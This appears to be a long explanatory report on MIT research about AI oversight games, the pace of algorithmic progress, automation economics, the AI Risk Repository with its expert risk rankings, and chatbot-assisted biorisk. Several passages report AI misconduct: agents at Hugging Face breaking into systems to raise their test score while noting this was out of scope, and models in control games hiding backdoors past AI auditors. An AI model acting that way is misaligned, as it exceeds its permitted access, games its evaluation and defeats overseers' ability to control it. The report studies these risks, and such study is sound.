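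Engels and colleagues used ordinary models as the opponents and told them to act against the overseer. A model with its own reasons to evade supervision might be more persistent, or might behave well until the stakes were high. In the Backdoor Code game, the hidden flaws only had to get past automated tests and an AI auditor, and people could often spot them easily. More capable models won this game more often because more of their flawed programs worked, and those programs were no harder to detect. Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so a model can gain points by being agreeable rather than intelligent.

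Some of these differences make the games too pessimistic. A company can search logs, restrict a model's access, and have people examine anything suspicious, instead of relying only on one weaker model to read a transcript. Other differences make the games too optimistic. Every game except Debate has a single opponent, and in Mafia five overseers work together to find it. At Hugging Face, the opponents worked together, and the overseers didn't yet know they had opponents.

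## How fast AI improves and replaces work

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to improve their oversight of it. Neil Thompson's group, FutureTech, tries to measure and explain the speed of that improvement. A developer can improve a language model by using more computing power or by finding better algorithms, meaning designs and training methods that get the same result with less computing. The distinction matters for Max Tegmark's argument about recursive self-improvement, because AI systems that do research might find better algorithms very quickly but couldn't build chip factories as fast.

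### More computing or better algorithms

Developers usually change both at once, which makes the two hard to separate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a joint study by FutureTech and the research institute Epoch AI, used results from about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from a standard formula for a model's error *L*:

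$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of weights, *D* is the amount of training data, and *E* is the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from results. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as extra weights and extra data, each growing by a fixed percentage a year. The computing needed for training is roughly proportional to *N* times *D*, so they could combine the two growth rates into one. They found that the computing needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needed 1,000 chips to train one year would need about 350 the next.

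Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms improved performance as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have. Computing grew about a million-fold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in performance to that growth. They warned that nobody had directly observed a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms. Their formula treats all models in a given year as benefiting equally, regardless of size, but they suspected that some improvements only help large models.

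### Gains that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked experimentally for the 22,000-fold saving in computing attributed to better algorithms. They took a small modern model, swapped one component at a time for an older version, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same error. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together saved only a factor of 7.9.

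They then compared two designs at a range of sizes. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, underlies today's language models. Before it, many models used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. If the removable error of each design falls as a power of computing *C*, with exponents *α*₁ for the old design and *α*₂ for the new, the saving is

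$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-\alpha_1/\alpha_2}$$

When *α*₂ is larger, the saving grows with *C*. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the saving grew about 63% a year as developers of notable models increased their computing 4.1-fold a year. That is about a 2.2-fold increase in the saving for every tenfold increase in computing. The table gives their estimates for the scale of computing in 2023.

| Improvement | Saving at 2023 scale |
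|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7× |
| Improvements that help about equally at any scale | 2.6× |
| All of these together | about 3,360× |

The first two improvements depend on scale and account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data, many small improvements that the experiments missed, or errors in the extrapolation might explain the gap. For a very small model, trained with 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, a decade of better algorithms may have reduced the computation needed by only a factor of 20. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in capacity every two years, would give a 32-fold increase over ten years.

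Forecasters who extend the eight-month halving assume that algorithms will keep improving regardless of how much computing power is available. But if most of the gain came from using the Transformer, a 2017 design, at ever larger scale, a shortage of chips or electricity would slow algorithmic progress too. The measured rate also depends on which model is used as the baseline. A series of ever larger Transformers with one later improvement appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but by 0% a year when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

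*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies this to AI that does AI research. In its extreme case, better algorithms help only as long as developers have enough computing power to use them in training, so a sudden leap in algorithms wouldn't bring an equal leap in ability. This is a serious problem for the fastest version of Tegmark's scenario but doesn't rule it out, because the leading companies already have a lot of computing power, and automated researchers might find methods that work well at that scale.

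The largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the estimates for 2023 are a long extrapolation, and a slightly different exponent for the LSTM would change them a lot. The study also stops at methods from 2023, before companies relied so heavily on reinforcement learning and on models that reason at length before answering. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more computing in pretraining.

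### The price of a given ability

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of using AI models rather than the cost of training them. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on tests of graduate-level science, competition mathematics and software repair. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

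Some of that fall came from companies cutting their profit margins. To remove this effect, the researchers looked at open-weight models, which any company can run and sell, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They then divided out hardware improvement, about 1.3-fold a year. That left a fall of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms, broadly defined to include better training data. The estimate is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives 3.22 for the science test, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.54 to 6.75.

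The cost of running the best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year because they were larger and used more tokens to reason. When the researchers held cost constant, scores on the science test improved about half as fast. So part of the rise in record scores came from companies spending more.

An expensive ability can become cheap quickly, though. Gundlach and colleagues note that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a version of its o3 model on the puzzle test ARC-AGI in 2024. By July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, had verified a score of 98% from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task. The cost per task fell far faster than tenfold a year, but one test that developers have worked on for years may be a poor guide to prices in general.

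### Whether small budgets catch up

If algorithms help large developers most, one might expect the leaders to keep pulling away. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, published some months before the scaling experiments, argue that the gap will eventually close. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year (*g*ᵢ). Both benefit from hardware that improves 1.4-fold a year (*g*ₕ) and algorithms that improve 2.8-fold (*g*ₐ), the rate from the 2024 study. After *t* years, the difference between their errors is

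$$A\,\big[(g_a g_h)^t C_0\big]^{-\alpha} - A\,\big[(g_a g_h g_i)^t C_0\big]^{-\alpha}$$

where *C*₀ is the computing that $1,000 bought at the start, about 10²⁰ operations, *A* is 1,070 and *α* is 0.155. The leader moves ahead at first, but later runs out of error to remove, while the small developer is still improving.

The second column below shows the result under the paper's assumptions. The third column is an illustration that isn't in the paper. It assumes that the leader's algorithms still improve 2.8-fold a year but the small developer's improve only 1.4-fold, because the later experiments found much slower progress at small scale.

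| Years since $1,000 bought a leading model | Gap if algorithms help both equally | Gap if they help the small developer less |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The gap still closes in the third column, but after ten years it is more than three times as large. The group's later work therefore weakens the case that small developers will soon catch up by training their own models.

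The case is stronger for people who only want to use a model. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the price of running a model of a given quality falls ninefold a year, within the range that *The Price of Progress* found. In their data, models in a fixed price range had come much closer to the best models. The gap for models of a fixed size was constant or growing, though they call those data inconclusive.

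They also describe cases where the argument may fail. The argument depends on every model learning to predict the same human text, but reinforcement learning can teach skills that the text doesn't contain. A small difference in error can also decide a contest between opponents, such as attackers and defenders in computer security, so defenders with a slightly weaker model might do much worse than the table suggests. Where the argument holds, limits on computing would only delay the spread of dangerous abilities.

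### When automation saves money

Even if a model can do a task, a company may not use it for that task. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether automating 420 visual tasks, such as checking products for damage, would save money. Earlier studies had mostly estimated "exposure", the share of work that AI might be able to do. Svanberg and colleagues asked people who knew the jobs how accurate a computer vision system would have to be, then compared the cost of building and running that system for five years with the wages it would replace.

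Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have spoiled takes about 6% of a baker's time, so a system that did it perfectly would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year. That is much less than the system would cost. A larger bakery could spread the cost over more workers. The researchers call the size above which the system would pay for itself the minimum viable scale.

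High accuracy is especially expensive. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues use, halving a system's error rate takes about 320 times as many training examples. They concluded that American businesses would find it worthwhile to automate vision tasks that account for only 23% of the wages they pay for such work. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, which summarises the work, predicts a disruptive first phase as companies automate the tasks that are already profitable to automate, then a slower one while they wait for costs to fall or for new ways of selling AI.

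Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, dropped the assumption that a system has to match the worker it replaces. A company could buy a cheaper, less accurate system and keep people for the cases it can't handle. This was often the cheapest choice, even when full automation was possible. At the level of single firms, companies could profitably automate work that accounts for about 11% of the pay for vision tasks. That share rises sharply if one supplier builds a system and sells it to every company with the same task. The earlier estimate of 23% used a different method, so the drop doesn't mean that automation has become less attractive.

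A bakery can already pay a few dollars for help with its invoices from a language model that was very expensive to train. The earlier bakery example still shows that fitting AI into a particular workplace can be expensive, but neither percentage is a reliable estimate for chatbots and agents.

### Rising tides and crashing waves

For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the FutureTech team took 6,648 tasks from a US government database of occupations, wrote realistic examples, and had 41 language models attempt them. People with experience of each job gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the work without edits. Overall, 60% of the answers scored at least 7, but only 27% were better than an average worker's.

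The title describes two ways in which AI might spread through work. In a crashing wave, models go from nearly always failing at a group of tasks to nearly always succeeding, and workers get little warning. In a rising tide, models slowly improve at nearly everything. To tell the two apart, Mertens and colleagues measured how the probability of success *p* changes with *T*, the time a person needs for the task:

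$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log_{10} T$$

A steep slope *b* means that models succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so each improvement suddenly lets them do a new group of tasks. The survey found a slope of only −0.27, which means that a model that succeeds at 60% of tasks of one length should succeed at about 53% of tasks that take ten times as long. In data from METR, which tests models mainly on software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08, so the same increase in length would lower the success rate from 60% to about 34%.

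On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, models will complete most of the surveyed kinds of task acceptably 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues call this an upper bound, because growth in computing may slow.

The survey is good evidence about written answers but much weaker evidence about whole jobs, because every prompt contained all the information the model needed and the researchers asked for answers of no more than 700 words. Real work often requires finding the right file, using software or asking a colleague for clarification. An agent's success at these tasks could depend much more on their length, because one mistake can spoil everything that follows.

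METR's own measure is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and found that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considers its tests unreliable beyond 16 hours.

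The survey's doubling time of 2.7 months is misleadingly close to METR's. Success rates in the survey fall only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small gain lets a model do long tasks as reliably as it used to do much shorter ones. If success rates fell as steeply as METR's, the improvement that Mertens and colleagues observed would have doubled the task length only about every 11 months. They therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate.

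Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, also shows fast progress. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, close to Epoch's reported trend of 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress in narrower fields has been more abrupt. On the hardest tier of Epoch's FrontierMath problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of those problems.

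The two patterns can coexist. Companies train models most heavily on work that a program can check, and METR's tasks also mostly have clear right answers, unlike a social worker's case notes. Mertens and colleagues think this difference between kinds of task may be the most important reason their results differ from METR's.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu expects much smaller economic effects. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimated how much AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. He put the share at about 4.6% over ten years and the saving at about 14.4%:

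$$0.046 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. With the extra investment that AI would encourage, he expects GDP to rise by 1.1% to 1.6% over the same period, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. In *A new look at the economics of AI*, Walsh compares Acemoglu's view with a Goldman Sachs forecast of 7%.

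The share of tasks is the most outdated part of Acemoglu's calculation. He multiplied an estimate that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by the 23% that Svanberg and colleagues had found worth automating. That 23% was calculated for vision systems that each company would have to build for itself, at prices from before the steep falls reported in *The Price of Progress*. The 20% also looks low. The tasks in the FutureTech survey make up about a third of those in the government database, and the survey left out others that had passed the same screening. But the screening required a time saving of only 10%, and a count of tasks doesn't show how much companies pay for each one.

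The evidence against the 14.4% figure is weaker. The figure relies on early experiments with people who used a chatbot as an assistant, and an agent that finishes a task alone could save more. But Mertens and colleagues measured whether the work was acceptable, and someone still has to find the 30% or so that isn't. In a law office, checking ten contracts to find the three bad ones could use up most of the time saved.

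Suppose instead that AI could affect a third of tasks, that automating half of those would be profitable, and that the average saving would be 30%. The gain would be 0.33 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 5% over ten years. These inputs are guesses, but none seems extreme in 2026, and the result is more than seven times Acemoglu's. His estimate now looks too low for what AI could do, but it could still prove right if companies adopt AI slowly. Even a 5% gain would add only about half a percentage point a year to American productivity growth, which has averaged about 2%.

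The formula counts only cheaper ways to do existing tasks, so it leaves out things like new drugs and new industries. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* notes that many other academic economists expect far larger effects on growth. Acemoglu would probably reply that nobody has yet shown where the new tasks and products will come from. The formula also doesn't cover Tegmark's scenario, in which AI speeds up invention.

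### Data that would settle the pace

FutureTech could repeat its survey with the same tasks and current models. If the trend it measured has continued, the success rate on 90-minute tasks should be about 79% by the end of 2026. A much higher figure would support the fast view. Researchers should also give some of the tasks to agents with real files and software, and record how long people take to check and correct the results. If the slope became as steep as METR's, workers could expect more sudden changes than the survey suggests.

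The best evidence on whether algorithmic gains depend on scale would come from a period in which the leading developers stopped increasing the computing power they use for training. If the gains do depend on scale, the yearly rise in Epoch's index should then fall well below 14 points. If it didn't, the case for fast recursive self-improvement would be much stronger. Developers could provide evidence sooner by publishing comparisons of old and new training methods, including reinforcement learning, at several scales up to their largest.

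Economic data will take longer. A gain of 0.07% a year is too small to detect in national productivity figures, so those figures can't confirm Acemoglu's estimate. An extra half percentage point a year might show up after several years. Before then, payroll and sales records from companies that adopted AI at different times could show whether they produce more with the same staff, and how much of the saving they spend on checking the AI's output.

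## Cataloguing and ranking AI risks

If AI is improving quickly, companies and governments have to decide which dangers to prepare for first. Most of MIT's groups study one danger closely, but FutureTech's MIT AI Risk Initiative studies the full range of them and asks experts which are the worst.

### Building the AI Risk Repository

The initiative's main product is the AI Risk Repository, a free public database. Each entry is a type of risk taken from an existing framework, meaning a document that divides AI risks into categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the search for these frameworks, which excluded documents that covered only one kind of risk, one industry or one product, and any that were not in English.

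In April 2024 the researchers searched an index of academic papers and seven preprint servers. They also followed citations in both directions and asked experts what was missing, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Two people screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their choices and moved the most promising records to the top. They stopped after 50 irrelevant records in a row, leaving 9,343 unread.

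This saves a lot of work but can miss relevant papers. By the first stopping point, only three of the four papers that the team already knew to be important had turned up, and the fourth was several thousand places further down. The team switched to a different model, which ranked the missing paper in the first two. Of the 43 documents that qualified, only 21 came from the database search, while citations led to 13 and experts suggested nine.

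The team copied each risk into a spreadsheet in its original wording, with the page number, so users can check an entry against its source. They tried not to interpret what the writers meant.

### Sorting by cause and by harm

Slattery and colleagues found that some frameworks explained how AI becomes dangerous, while others listed the harms it does. They found that no single scheme could cover both, so they made two. For each, they took an existing scheme, tried it on a sample of risks, revised it where risks didn't fit, and repeated this until no more changes were needed.

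The classification by cause grew out of a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The classification records whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal, and whether it happens before or after deployment. Unclear and mixed cases go under "other". AI systems are given as the cause of 42% of the risks and humans as the cause of 38%. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it.

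The classification by harm began as a 2022 list of six kinds of risk from language models. That list had no place for AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, attacks on AI systems, or races between developers, so the team expanded it to seven domains with 24 subdomains. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a preprint they updated in April 2025, gave these figures:

| Domain | Example of a subdomain | Share of entries | Share of frameworks covering it |
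|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals | 26% | 75% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralisation | 19% | 76% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Fraud and scams | 16% | 71% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination | 15% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | Leaks of personal information | 12% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance | 7% | 49% |
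| Misinformation | False information | 4% | 46% |

The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to classify under either scheme. The labels here follow the published definitions and are not the initiative's own. The cause is an AI system, because the agents carried out the attack. They broke in to raise their score, and one of them noted that this was outside the scope of the test. The harm therefore counts as intentional, because it was an expected result of pursuing a goal. The attack happened during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI hadn't released, so it was pre-deployment at least for that model.

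The subdomain "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values" fits best, because its definition mentions reward hacking. But the break-in also involved dangerous capabilities, and about 1,200 agents planned it together, so "multi-agent risks" could also apply. The team's rule is to pick only the most relevant subdomain.

Someone who shares Heidy Khlaaf's view of the break-in would instead label the cause human and the harm unintentional, because OpenAI set the task and weakened the models' refusals. The classification can record either view, but it doesn't resolve the dispute over whether to blame rogue machines or human error. This matters for the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures that uses MIT's categories. Simon Mylius, an engineer at the initiative, generated its labels automatically, and in a case like this the label depends on a disputed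 judgement.

### What the number of entries shows

The Repository had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks in August 2024, 1,612 from 65 in April 2025, and 1,725 from 74 by December 2025. The total depends heavily on which frameworks the team adds. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025), nine frameworks added about 600 entries in April 2025, twice as many as 13 frameworks had added in December 2024.

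So the growth shows how much people are writing about AI risk, and is not evidence that AI has become more dangerous. The 1,725 entries also cover fewer than 1,725 different dangers, because "privacy risks" and "leaking sensitive information" can be separate entries, and the same danger can appear once for every framework that lists it.

Counting how often a risk is mentioned doesn't measure how dangerous it is. In April 2025, AI that works unreliably made up 9% of the database's entries, toxic content 8%, and competition between developers 1%, but this doesn't mean that toxic content is eight times as dangerous as competition between developers. Slattery and colleagues say that the database doesn't capture how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks affect one another.

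The counts are more useful for finding gaps. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and the most thorough covers 20. A company that based its safety review on a typical framework would leave out two thirds of the subdomains. Only 7% of the frameworks include risks from many AI systems acting together, which looks like a serious omission after the break-in.

One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary. Nobody has yet tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way, and Slattery and colleagues recommend such a test.

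### Asking experts which risks are worst

When the Repository first came out, Peter Slattery told VentureBeat (*MIT releases comprehensive database of AI risks*) that the next phase should show which risks concerned experts most. The results appeared in June 2026 in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see how others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which took place between September and November 2025.

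Panellists rated only the risks they said they knew about. As many as 163 claimed expertise in AI's lack of transparency, but only 34 did in environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
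| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global collapse of democracy |

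Suppose a panellist put 5 points on negligible harm, 15 on minor, 35 on substantial, 30 on severe and 15 on catastrophic. That would mean a 15% chance of catastrophe and an average severity of 3.35 out of 5.

Each respondent answered for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no additional measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to address those risks. These are the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, with each one's share of the Repository for comparison.

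| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | With pragmatic mitigations | Share of Repository entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 5% |
| Competition between developers | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% | 1% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 4% |
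| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 3% |

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 stayed at 5% or more, and five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment.

### How seriously to take a 10% chance

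"Catastrophic" covers very different events here. A million deaths would be among the worst disasters in history, but $100 billion in losses, spread over five years and the whole world economy, might hardly be noticeable. One panellist thought it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year with pragmatic measures. At that rate, losses would reach the $100 billion threshold in five years without a million deaths. Saeri and colleagues had already raised the threshold from $10 billion because some risks cause more damage than that every year.

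A panellist could therefore give a high estimate without expecting anything close to an existential catastrophe. In forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%.

The percentages are also averages, and Saeri and colleagues say that the experts disagreed sharply about catastrophic outcomes. If 90 people answered 2% and 10 answered 85%, the average would be 10.3%, even though nine in ten thought catastrophe very unlikely.

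The panel never estimated the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding the 18 figures together would not give it. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 85%. If the same few events caused all of them, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest single figure.

Some of the risks overlap. According to the study's supplement, the team chose the Repository's categories partly because their designers meant them to be mutually exclusive, but Slattery and colleagues say the domains overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon probably belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The two highest probabilities may therefore partly reflect the same worry.

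The panel's makeup may also have affected the ratings. The team invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete a three-round survey about it, and specialists in each risk rated it. Of the panellists who gave a region, 79% were from Europe or North America and only two people were from Africa.

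Saeri and colleagues accept most of this. They add that specialists often give much higher probabilities of extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records. They chose specialists anyway because generalist forecasters may not know enough to compare 24 technical risks. They also say the panel's estimates are broadly within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. That is a weak defence, since a risk estimated at 10% could then really be 1%.

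The panel's findings support taking the risks seriously. Even a 1% chance of a million deaths within five years would be far more than engineers accept for a dam, and Saeri and colleagues use dam safety as one of their comparisons. The panel's ranking is also useful as a rough guide. The top five scores differ by only 0.05 points, so their order means very little, but they do suggest that competition between developers deserves far more attention than the 1% of entries that cover it.

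The ranking is least reliable for harms that the scale leaves out. Overreliance on AI came 20th for severity, but eighth when all the panellists chose the three risks that concerned them most. None of the scale's ten kinds of harm covers loneliness or emotional dependence, which may explain some of the difference. The scale also omits harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues left AI welfare out of their charts.

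### Who is exposed and who should act

The panel also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable seven groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. AI users and members of the public affected by AI mostly got 4 or 5 for vulnerability, though the affected public got only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models got 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Companies that supply computing power or data mostly got 2 for vulnerability. Among industries, the panel considered information, finance and national security the most exposed.

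The panel agreed much more on extreme ratings than on middle ones. Answers met the team's standard for consensus 81% of the time where the typical vulnerability rating was 5, but only 14% of the time where it was 3.

One dissenter compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law held knife makers responsible for stabbings, they would make blunt, useless knives and criminals would use clubs instead. This is a fair warning about asking a developer to prevent every misuse. It applies less well to agents because an agent, unlike a knife, can get into another company's computers on its own. Another panellist thought the others were too lenient on cloud companies, because many developers switch on their supplier's bias detection and assume it works.

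Better evidence could settle some of the disagreement about exposure, but Saeri and colleagues say the disagreement about responsibility is mostly about values. They are more worried that the people with the most power to reduce the risks suffer little of the harm. A developer that slows down to make its model safer pays the whole cost and may lose customers, while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Max Tegmark similarly argues that company leaders can't stop on their own.

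The panel was less pessimistic than Tegmark about what ordinary measures could do. It thought pragmatic mitigations would cut the chance of a catastrophe from competition by about ten percentage points, one of the largest reductions in the study. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately didn't specify the measures, so panellists may have had different ones in mind, such as a treaty or a voluntary code.

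### Matching risks with safeguards and laws

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) describes the initiative's first attempt to list safeguards against AI risks, but does not examine which ones work. The team collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security measures, operational processes, and transparency and accountability.

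Like the Repository, this is a list of what people have proposed. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extends it with measures that organisations took after real incidents. A company may adopt a measure after a failure because it is cheap or looks good, so a measure's popularity is poor evidence that it would prevent another failure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative tells users to distinguish its list of safeguards from evidence that they work.

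The initiative published an update to its map of laws, policies and standards in April 2026. For each document, the map records the risks and industries covered, where the document applies, whom it addresses and its legal status. Legal status is especially important because voluntary guidelines can mention the same risks as laws without obliging anyone to act on them.

The *MIT AI Risk Navigator*, an interactive website from MIT FutureTech, connects the map to the Repository, the safeguards, the incidents and the experts' ratings. A regulator worried about fraud could use it to find descriptions of the risk, reported cases and existing rules in one place. The initiative calls the site a prototype and warns that some of its analyses may be preliminary.

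### Use by companies and governments

Most of the evidence that people use this work comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative itself. Its clearest example is Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. The company's head of AI says it drew on the Repository and the list of safeguards to build a system connecting more than 100 regulations with more than 80 risk scenarios. The non-profit Partnership on AI uses the categories to look for patterns in real incidents.

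*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares the risks that OpenAI prioritises for testing with the Repository's 24 subdomains. This is a good use of a long list, since it can reveal what a shorter one leaves out. OpenAI may still have good reasons to concentrate on a few severe risks.

The evidence of government use is weaker. The initiative mentions talks at two American agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and citations in the 2025 and 2026 International AI Safety Reports. These suggest that officials have probably heard of the work, but they don't show that it has changed a rule.

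Large companies also show little sign of organising their safeguards around particular risks. *Unmitigated?* (November 2026) reports that 71 of the 100 largest companies disclose at least some measures against AI risks but rarely say which risk a measure addresses. If a bank says only that it monitors its AI systems, an outsider can't tell whether the bank is looking for leaked customer data or for agents that exceed their permissions.

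Companies may know more than they publish, and existing disclosure rules don't press them to publish more. The Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary international reporting scheme, issued a new version of its framework in May 2026, but it still has no questions about which risks a company faces or which safeguard addresses each risk. *Unmitigated?* recommends requiring companies to report both. They could classify the risks using the Repository's 24 subdomains and the safeguards using the 72 subcategories of good practice that NIST already lists.

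## AI and dual-use biology

The experts in FutureTech's survey rated weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe AI risks. Kevin Esvelt's group at the Media Lab studies one such risk, a pandemic started deliberately with help from AI.

Biologists call research dual-use when the same knowledge could do good or serious harm. A method for growing a virus can help one team make a vaccine and another make a weapon. A chatbot that explains the method is also dual-use, and it usually can't distinguish between the two teams when it gets a question.

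### Why wider access worries Esvelt

Esvelt helped to propose gene drives, which could in principle let a few people alter a whole wild species. Esvelt (2025) lists his gene-drive papers under "Personal history/bias" in *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse*, a set of slides for the California Assembly.

His argument about pandemics is largely about how many people could cause one. In 2022 he estimated that up to 30,000 researchers had the skills to assemble one well-studied type of virus from synthetic DNA. If, for illustration, one in a million people with those skills used them to attempt an attack each year, there would be an attempt about every 33 years. If AI gave 3 million people the same ability, there would be about three a year, even if nobody had become more malicious. Defence is also slow. Covid-19 spread around the world in weeks, while vaccines and treatments took more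 than a year to develop and distribute.

The illustration assumes that the newcomers would be as willing as the experts and as likely to succeed. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that most people don't want to commit terrorism, and the few who do rarely have the expertise. That helps explain why biological attacks have been rare. It is also why Esvelt worries about AI, which could give that expertise to people who already have the motive.

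### An hour with chatbots

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), by Soice, Rocha, Esvelt and colleagues, describes an exercise in MIT's Safeguarding the Future course. Students and instructors without scientific training formed three groups of three or four. Each group had an hour to find out whether chatbots, including GPT-4, could help a non-expert cause a pandemic.

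The chatbots named four candidate viruses, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed to published methods and commercial services. They seldom refused. Soice and colleagues say that none of the four viruses is especially likely to cause a pandemic if someone releases it deliberately, and that chatbots couldn't yet guide a beginner through the whole process. They attribute this mostly to the lack of public knowledge about suitable viruses. They expect chatbots to make a more dangerous virus widely accessible if scientists identify one.

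They also call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. The students had already heard experts talk about deliberate pandemics, so they knew roughly what to look for. The main flaw is that no group used only a search engine. Students could search on their own devices during the exercise, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added.

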